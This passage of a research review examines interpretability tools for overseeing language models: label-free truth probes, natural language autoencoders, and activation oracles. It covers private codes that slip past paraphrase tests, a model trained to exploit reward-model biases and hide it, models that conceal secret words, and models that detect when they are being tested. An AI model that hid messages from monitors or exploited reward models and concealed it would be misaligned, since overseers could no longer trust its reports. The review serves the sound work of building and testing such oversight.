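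The experiments also show that too much coherence can hurt accuracy. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 maths problems based on its other answers. In early trials the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow, coherent and inaccurate set, so they drew half of the new answers from the model's original behaviour. In the best setting, accuracy then rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The peak accuracy within each run averaged 45.9% and came at about round 20 on average, though the timing varied widely. Some of the gap between peak and final accuracy probably comes from picking the best of 40 noisy rounds, but a developer without labels would not know when to stop.

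### Stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks are too easy. In most of them, truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer that the model can give. They built datasets that lack each of these properties and tested CCS, PCA, several prompting methods and *easy-to-hard* probes, which learn from labels on a much easier task. They did not run ICM, but they included a prompting method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found similarly accurate.

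**Prominent features other than truth.** The researchers gave a Llama model two solutions to a maths problem and added that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and cluster normalization did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2.

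Political statements were harder. When the prompt was about whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's predictions matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

**Imbalanced data.** Normalization can remove the truth signal along with the signal from the final word. Suppose a direction has the value +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and 99% of the training claims are correct. The texts that affirm a claim then average 0.98, so normalization shifts the correct claims to 0.02 and the incorrect ones to −1.98. The signal nearly vanishes for the correct claims, and it would vanish completely if every claim were correct.

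As this would suggest, CCS and PCA did much worse on maths solutions when all the training examples were correct. But when all the examples were incorrect, they did at least as well as with balanced data. The same argument does not predict this result, which surprised the researchers.

They also tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only an easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model told malicious sequences from safe ones with an AUC above 0.75. The probe scored 0.87. It had learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, so the imbalance could not affect it. The same approach scored only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

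**Questions the model cannot answer.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the maths solutions extreme scores and the value judgements intermediate ones. The researchers calculated what share of the total variance in scores came from the maths solutions. This share is 50% if both kinds of claim have the same distribution of scores, and close to 100% if the value judgements all get intermediate scores. Every method without labels for the task itself stayed below 60%, including some with an AUC above 0.8 on the maths.

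Canavan and colleagues tried to improve the probes in two ways. They combined up to 256 probes, in case some of them tracked truth, and they mixed label-free training with labels from an easy task, so that the labels would exclude irrelevant features. Both methods helped in some tests. Ensembles built from many principal components were the only methods whose predictions on the political statements matched factual accuracy better than political leaning. But no combination was reliable across the tests, and none fixed the overconfidence on value judgements.

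Even these results somewhat overstate how well the label-free probes work, because the researchers used the true labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true". A developer trying to catch an AI breaking the law in ways that people cannot recognize would have no labels for making that choice or for discovering that the probe had failed.

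## Explanations trained to reconstruct activations

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model describes an activation in English and another reconstructs the activation from that description. When two networks train together, the words they exchange can take on meanings that differ from ordinary English. Researchers had already found this problem in a simpler method for explaining text classifiers.

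### Private codes in selective rationalization

In selective rationalization, a network called the selector picks a few words from a text, and another called the predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Developers train the two together for accuracy, hoping that the selected words, called the rationale, will be the reasons for the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) points out that a selector that can work out the label itself could instead signal it through the position of the words it picks. For example, it could pick the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case in which the selector picks a comma for one class and a period for the other. The predictor is always right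 and the rationale is as short as possible, but a reader learns nothing about why a review is positive.

Something similar seems to happen in practice. Yu and colleagues trained an existing method on reviews of how beers look. One reviewer praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam left on the glass), but the selector chose "dark-brown/black color". Most reviews begin with the colour, so a selector can nearly always find a colour word. The researchers suspect that it used some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one.

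Their remedy adds a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words left out. The selector is trained to make this network fail, so it cannot select just a comma and leave out the informative words. They also tried giving the selector a classifier's guess at the label, which makes a private code easier to form. Without the third network, this version reached 87.1% accuracy, but human annotators had marked only 68% of the selected words as relevant. With the third network, accuracy fell slightly to 86.2%, but the share of relevant words rose to 86%, so comparing accuracy alone would have favored the version with worse rationales.

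Chang and colleagues instead added a rival selector, which is trained to pick words from texts of the other class that look like the original selector's choices. It can easily copy a comma, since both classes contain commas, but few positive reviews contain a phrase like "pretty gross". The original selector therefore does best by selecting words that are more common in its own class.

A private code can also start by accident. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu et al., 2025), a selector picked about 10% of each text without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full texts scored only about 58% on the fragments, so they contained little real evidence. The first predictor had learned accidental patterns, and it did much worse on new texts. In ordinary training, the selector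 would then learn to supply more of those patterns.

### How an NLA learns to write

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the target model, which itself stays fixed.

- The *verbalizer* (a general name for a language model that describes another model's activations in words) receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding. It then writes a description made up of four or five short passages.
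- The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

Every activation h is scaled to length 1. If z is the description and ĥ(z) is the activation reconstructed from it, the error is ‖h − ĥ(z)‖². If the NLA's average error is 0.15 and always predicting the mean activation would give 0.5, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

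Training has two stages. The first, the *warm start*, is necessary because an untrained verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when it does. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it which features a language model would be using to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to write Claude's answers from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from Claude's answers. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Because Claude saw only the text, the verbalizer starts out imitating Claude's guesses about what the activations contain.

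The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For the open models, each step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor produces an estimate from each one, and a smaller error earns a higher reward. If the errors are 0.30, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.22, training makes the last two descriptions more likely and the first two less likely.
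3. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression, with the true activations as targets.

A KL penalty also discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the word choices it learned in the warm start. With this procedure, NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

The warm start and the penalty keep the text readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough training would probably garble the text even with a warm start, though they have not seen this happen. Another degenerate solution could be for the verbalizer to copy out the original text. NLAs sometimes quote from it, but they cannot copy all of it, because the descriptions are under 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

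### Tests for hidden codes

To look for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and measured how much FVE fell. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Summarizing the descriptions or removing their contradictions caused large drops, but these edits also remove information, so the drops are not clear evidence of a code.

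These tests would catch a code that relies on particular words or their order. They would probably miss a consistent change of meaning, such as the swap of "hostile" and "friendly" described earlier, because paraphrasing the text or translating it into French would preserve the swap.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this point. Let π be any rule that replaces each possible description with a different one, without ever giving two descriptions the same replacement. Suppose the verbalizer writes π(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor reverses the rule before doing anything else. Then the reconstruction is

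ĥ(π⁻¹(π(z))) = ĥ(z),

so every score based on reconstruction stays the same, while someone who takes the text literally now reads different claims. This is a tie, like the one between truth and any other yes-or-no property in contrast-consistent search. The KL penalty does break the tie, but in favour of the way the verbalizer wrote after the warm start, whether or not that was accurate.

The proof does not show that training produces such codes. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for them in small NLAs trained on stories and market scenes that a program generated from templates, so Dingeto knew exactly which facts each activation could contain. A private code here is a false detail that the reconstruction depends on. Codes developed in all five runs of standard training. In one case, the verbalizer filled in a detail that the target model had not yet read, and the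 reconstructor used it as a signal for something else.

Dingeto confirmed that the codes were private by giving the same descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer. The share of code-carrying details that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true details kept their effect. If the new reconstructor had been worse overall, the true details would have lost their effect too.

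Full-sized NLAs show less sign of this. Denamganaï made a similar swap with NLAs that Anthropic had released for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen, an outside reconstructor recognised true statements from the descriptions as well as the original did. For Gemma, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests that it and the model writing the descriptions had developed some conventions of their own.

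Dingeto also tried changing the target model so that its activations moved closer to their reconstructions. At every strength tested, this removed information that a probe could previously read, although the model predicted text as well as before. Newly trained probes could not recover the information either. The cause is much the same as in learning from paired views. Two vectors can be made to agree by removing from one whatever the other lacks, and here the reconstruction lacked most of the details.

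### True themes and false details

Even without a private code, many claims in NLA descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check descriptions from Claude Opus 4.6's NLA against the original texts. About 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% about finer details. The false claims were usually related to the text in some way.

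A false claim should not help the reconstructor, so removing one should increase the error less than removing a true claim. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, this held on average, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Claims that the verbalizer repeated at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

Dingeto's audit of the released Qwen NLA suggests why the details are so unreliable. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound, because the method also missed most cases in a check where the activation was known to contain the information. However, probes also recovered little specific information from the activations, while recovering the general topic about three times as accurately. A verbalizer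 that has learned to write specific descriptions may have to make up details the activation does not contain.

The false claims could also come from the warm start. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with the same procedure but different warm starts. For one warm start, the researchers asked Claude to write false statements about each text instead of its best guesses. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the verbalizers' claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

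| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements almost caught up on FVE, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Training does remove some false text. A sentence about destroying Carthage, added to every description in the warm start, disappeared within 100 training steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation cannot help the reconstructor, and it takes up room in a description limited to 150 tokens. A false statement that varies with the input can help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

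The researchers offer two explanations for the high FVE, which could both be true. One is that a few true fragments account for most of it. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which covers the last token, matters far more than the others. In a quick experiment, an NLA whose warm start used only that final paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages for texts about textile crafts, the reconstructor can learn to treat those villages as a sign of textile crafts.

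This small test used one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for its own Qwen NLA. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims than either of these, yet its FVE was only 0.61, so a higher FVE does not mean a more truthful NLA when the target models differ.

### Usefulness and confabulation rise together

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and measured the usefulness and truthfulness of the descriptions separately as training went on. To measure usefulness, they gave a language model only the description and asked it questions about the text or about what the target model would do next. To measure confabulation, they had a separate judge count the claims that the text contradicted or did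 not support.

The usefulness test included pairs of similar texts with different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only the lending of a book does not help identify the lender. Compared with no description, the right description raised the judge's log probability for the correct answer by 0.19–0.29 nats at the end of the warm start and by 0.31–0.49 nats later in training. The maximum improvement for a question with two possible answers is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the descriptions by then carried a good deal of information beyond the topic.

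Over the same period, the share of unsupported claims rose by up to 11 percentage points, and the writing got worse. Lek and colleagues combined these two changes into an index and found that it correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. These correlations are weak evidence that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated.

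A mostly false description can still be useful for answering questions that do not depend on the false parts. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer produced three different real names, all wrong. A reader of the description would still learn that the text was about a person's real name, which could be enough to pick the right continuation from a list of ten. But an overseer who wanted to know who the person was would be misled.

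Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found that confabulation stayed roughly flat during training. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Anthropic's NLAs for Claude | False-start experiment | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target models | Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Qwen2.5-7B | Three open models with 7–12 billion parameters |
| Writer of the warm-start texts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
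| Longest description | Under 500 tokens | 150 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Judge of the claims | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Confabulation during training | Roughly flat | Rose | Rose |

Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. The size of the target model plausibly matters. When Lek and colleagues applied their own test to four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 93% of claims were unsupported for the 7-billion-parameter model, 83% for the 12-billion-parameter model, and 76% for each of two larger models. But this test compared finished NLAs, so it does not show how confabulation changed during training. The two teams agree that writing quality declines. They also agree that training does not reduce confabulation, which is surprising if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones.

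### A true description that earns no reward

Lek and colleagues identify a further problem with rewarding reconstruction. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four vectors of length 1, pointing right, left, up or down:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1).

A verbalizer receives the activation (1, 0) and writes "horizontal", which is true and rules out half the possibilities. The reconstructor must then output a single vector. If it outputs "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. If it outputs "up", the error is 2 in both cases. The best possible average with no description is also 2, so writing "horizontal" does not reduce the average error.

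In general, when all vectors have length 1, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that the description z could refer to. For "horizontal", right and left cancel out, so μ(z) is zero. Compare the description "right or up". It also rules out half the possibilities, but its average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the error falls to 0.59. Both descriptions carry ln 2 nats of information, and only one earns a reward.

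Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description,

x = a h + b ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise and a² + b² = 1. The reconstructor has to remove the noise. Suppose b/a is 0.6 and the noisy copy, divided by a, is (0.55, 0.5). Without a description, "right" has a probability of about 51% and "up" about 44%. The best estimate lies between them, at (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out "up", so the best estimate moves to (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.01. The true description now earns a reward.

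The researchers add up this benefit over many noise levels. With almost no noise, the reconstructor can recover the answer from the copy alone, so the description makes no difference. With almost pure noise, the reconstructor can only predict an average, as before. Over the whole range, "horizontal" is worth about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the amount of information it contains.

In the table, "continuation" is how often the judge chose the right continuation from ten options, and "behaviour" is a score for predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

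| Target model | Training | Continuation (%) | Behaviour (%) | Unsupported claims (%) | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary NLA | 97.6 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 96.6 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary NLA | 96.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 96.2 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary NLA | 96.0 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
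| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 95.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA was about as useful as the ordinary method and confabulated less. Most of its claims were still unsupported, though, because it mainly keeps confabulation from rising above its level after the warm start. The new reward may not explain all of the improvement. Flow-NLA scored descriptions with a slowly changing average of recent reconstructors, while the ordinary method used the latest one, and the researchers mention other differences in how they ran the models. The four-direction example does not settle how much the reward contributed, because it shows only that a true statement can go unrewarded, not that a false one earns a reward. Flow-NLA can still reward a false statement that helps the reconstructor.

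### What NLAs have found

NLAs have still led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

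Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also tested NLAs against a known answer, using language models trained to conceal a secret word (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*). They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and gave the difference to a verbalizer. Its descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

In a harder task set by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training had included invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training had taught the Haiku model to exploit many of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The agent succeeded if it found the common cause of these behaviors, which was that the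 model knew about the biases and was exploiting them.

According to Anthropic, the agent won 12–15% of the time with an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model. Earlier work had found that an SAE could help if its training data included the invented documents, but in this test the NLA and the SAEs were trained only on generic text.

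The comparison still favours the NLA in one respect, because its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model and so had already learned about the invented study. Some of what it wrote may have come from that knowledge rather than from the activation. This would not matter to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the descriptions reflect what is in the activations. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

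### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation. They divide descriptions into an *identifying* clause, which lets the reconstructor determine which activation is meant, and a *characterizing* clause, which describes for the reader what that activation does in the model. In their example, the verbalizer describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first clause is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second would not change the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstruction.

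This follows from the objective, which depends on the description only through the reconstruction it produces. Characterizing clauses may still often be true, because the verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of a model that understands English, and training rewards accurate words whenever they improve the reconstruction. Experiments are needed to measure how often the clauses are true.

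The best evidence for these explanations comes from editing them. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", then reconstructed an activation from each version. They added the difference to the model's own activation, and the new rhyme followed the edit about half the time. In another experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often.

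Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal link between the activation and the model's choice, but reply that the link does not establish what the activation is. It could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer, and all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

Šekrst and Geld make the same objection to a result about tests. The NLA for Opus 4.6 indicated that the model suspected a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The figure also tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. They point out that an activation that registers only artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would show the same pattern. This is a fair reason not to call the activation a belief, but a signal that separates tests from real use is valuable to an overseer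 whether or not it reflects one.

Denamganaï tested what a reader can learn from the descriptions, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B and just under 100 conversations for each. A language model wrote a true statement about each conversation, then made false versions by changing one or two details. Various monitors, either language models or programs that used the reconstructor, tried to rank the true statement first. Denamganaï reported each result as a gain,

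gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor),

where the floor is the score that a monitor gets when it reads evidence from the wrong conversation. If the floor is 0.40, a score of 0.47 is a gain of 12%.

Monitors were good at telling which conversation a statement belonged to, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen, but much worse at telling a true statement from an altered one. On the second task, a language model that read the NLA's descriptions gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while the same model gained 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. So the descriptions often fail to settle simple facts about the text, as well as claims about what an activation does.

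An overseer who has the conversation can look those facts up, so NLAs are most needed for facts that the conversation does not settle. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could find this information in the activations of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Other verbalizers, for larger models or other kinds of question, might do better. Here, though, the activation held a fact about the model's own processing, and the training objective was not enough to make the verbalizer report it.

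Šekrst and Geld suggest testing characterizing clauses by the same editing method. A researcher changes the clause and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, its score does not support the clause, and the researcher should mark the clause as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the target model's activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the clause implies. This works well for rhymes and odd numbers, where the result is easy to see. It is harder for a hidden goal that affects behaviour only in rare situations, because the researcher must first know where to look.

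## Activation readers that answer without reading the activation

The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes whatever helps to rebuild an activation. Other verbalizers answer a question about the activation, such as whether the target model is hiding something, and developers judge them by whether the answer is right. These verbalizers are capable language models, so they can often answer correctly without using anything the target model knows or has worked out, even though the test looks stricter than reconstruction.

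### Three ways to question an activation

*Patchscopes*, a method from 2024, needs no training when the target and the verbalizer are the same model. As described in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026), a researcher runs the target on a text and copies the activation at the last token. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, such as "The official currency of x", replacing the activation at x with the copied one, and takes the model's continuation as the answer. Researchers usually try the insertion at every layer, which gives 32 answers for a 32-layer model, and count the attempt as correct if any of them is right.

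*LatentQA-style tuning* trains the verbalizer to match a written answer, given a question and the activations from every token position at one layer. The training data come from conversations in which an assistant has hidden instructions, for example to act like a pirate. A typical question is "What is the assistant's tone?"

*Activation oracles* use the same idea with more varied training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt with a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, a program takes each target activation v, rescales it to the length of the placeholder's own activation h, and adds it:

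h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three tasks. It answers questions about hidden instructions, answers yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review is positive), and predicts up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the activations. The last task makes up about 60% of the examples and needs no human labels. A forum post announcing *Activation Oracles* compares this task's role to that of self-supervised pretraining in language models.

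The correct answers in all three tasks are facts about text, so an oracle that recovers the text from the activations and answers from it can score as well as one that reads the target's conclusions. The training also doesn't reward expressing uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often answer even when confidence is low.

### Privileged information

Li and colleagues call information *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by outside methods such as prompting. For an overseer who already has the input text, privileged information is whatever they can learn from the internal states but not from the text.

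Suppose an overseer asks which country Alice comes from, and the verbalizer correctly answers "France". It could have got there by any of three routes:

- The target learned about Alice in training, and its activation carries that knowledge.
- The input text mentions that Alice is French, and the verbalizer recovers this from the activation.
- The verbalizer itself knows about Alice, or guesses from her name.

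Only the first gives the overseer privileged information. The other two can also combine. For example, a verbalizer can recover the name from the activation and supply the country from its own memory.

### A model that sees only the text

Earlier tests of Patchscopes and LatentQA tuning asked about simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. Li and colleagues repeated these tests on Llama 3.1 8B, then gave the same model only the input text and the question. The table shows the share of correct answers.

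| Task | Tuned verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product's maker | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On Ministral 8B, the text-only model did best, with an average of 0.68 compared with 0.61 for the tuned verbalizer and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

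The tie on Llama depends on giving all six tasks equal weight. The tuned verbalizer was significantly better on the two athlete tasks, which have the most examples, and it would lead by about 0.71 to 0.66 if every example counted equally. But the scoring disadvantaged the text-only model, because it counted only the first 20 tokens of an answer and untuned models tend to be wordy. Patchscopes was unstable, with its average rising from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel.

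A high score on these tasks is therefore no evidence of privileged information. The verbalizers may still read the target's knowledge, since this comparison cannot show whether they do.

### Rebuilding the input

The second route works only if activations preserve the text. To test this, Li and colleagues trained separate models to rebuild the input from activations at layer 15. With the activations from every token, the models rebuilt the text almost perfectly, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping words and phrases. With a single activation, the best score was 13. In one example, the rebuilt text still described a release in the United States but gave the date as September instead of May.

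An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. It averaged 0.64 again with text rebuilt from all the activations, and about 0.31 with text rebuilt from a single activation. Patchscopes scored higher than that, at 0.38, but it had many attempts at each question. Patchscopes averaged only about 0.10 with one insertion from the same layer.

Newer evaluations can have the same weakness. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) grades answers about a text's gist and details against the text, so a verbalizer that only recovered the input could get a perfect score.

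### When the target and the verbalizer know different things

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target on their biographies. They then ran the target on a prompt that gave only a name, such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and asked the verbalizer for that person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. In one version of the data, the attributes suited the names. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and in a third they made up fantasy names and attributes. The table shows the results for country.

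| Version | Example | Tuned verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the methods scored zero on all six fantasy attributes, although the target could name the right country 86% of the time. In the shuffled version, 94% of the tuned verbalizer's answers matched the original countries, which suited the names. The verbalizer had named the country that each name suggested, regardless of what the target had learned.

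Next, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on some of the fantasy people and tested it on others that only the target had been trained on. Accuracy across the six attributes averaged about 24% for the tuned verbalizer and 35% for Patchscopes. They take this as a sign that a verbalizer may need to share the target's knowledge. However, each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a verbalizer that had learned only the list of values could guess some answers correctly. In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer had been trained on the people and the target had not. A faithful reader would have scored zero, but the averages were about 27% and 37%.

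One objection is that the activations may not have contained the facts. A model reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna" probably doesn't need to retrieve his favourite drink, and a linear probe trained on the activations averaged only about 25%. The choice of layers may also matter, because the main results average over layers 1 to 15 of 32. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, using either that model's activations or another model's. On factual questions where the models disagreed, the model's own activations gave better predictions, but only from roughly 25–40% of the way through the network. They gave no advantage in mathematics. This suggests that activations can contain privileged information, but not in the early layers. However, Li and colleagues tried all the layers in early experiments and found worse performance.

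The objection could explain the zeros on the fantasy data, but not the 94% or the reverse experiment, in which the verbalizers gave confident answers that cannot have come from the target's knowledge.

### What activation oracles can do

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with shuffled attributes. On open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained verbalizer and about 14% for an oracle. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

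They also tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models hinted at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models followed encoded instructions, and on these the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles had never trained on activations from altered models. Text recovery alone does not easily explain their success, or that of the NLA audits that surfaced facts absent from the NLA's training data. But a much simpler method, starting a sentence such as "The secret is" and letting the model finish it, did better than the oracles on one of the three kinds of secret.

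A verbalizer can also name a secret word by luck if it favours common words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked for this in their NLA experiments. When they tested versions of one model that hid a different word, 40% of the descriptions still mentioned "book". So a correct answer of "book" is weak evidence until a researcher knows how often the verbalizer says it anyway.

### Identical words, different states

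The results were worse on more ordinary tasks. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles on Qwen3 models as they reasoned through problems. About half of the answers were too generic to be useful, for example that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Others were specific but wrong. When the model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

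One of their experiments is a particularly clear test of whether an oracle reads more than words. They gave the target either a complete problem or one with a key fact missing, such as a question about a swimming pool's floor area that didn't give its length and width. They then forced the target to write the same neutral phrase in both cases, and gave the oracle only the activations from that phrase. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases.

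Another experiment changed the mistake that made the target reconsider its reasoning. The oracle's explanation changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before the activations.

An oracle was also asked, without being given any activations, whether the target was censoring information about sensitive topics in China. It detected censorship in 7 of 9 runs without activations and in 5 of 9 with them. The oracle had started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained the censored facts. The samples are very small, but they show that an oracle can answer correctly without using the activation. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends a run without activations as a standard check.

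The oracles did detect one kind of internal change that was not visible in the target's text. When the researchers pushed the target's activations slightly towards a pirate theme, the oracles' answers mentioned the sea before the text had noticeably changed.

### Better training and a broader benchmark

In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues traced some of these problems to the training questions. Questions in LatentQA are often about details that an activation may not contain, which teaches a verbalizer to guess or stay vague. To replace them, the researchers had a language model split the target's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. The researchers also trained on text that the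 target had written, used activations from five layers instead of one, and inserted them more strongly.

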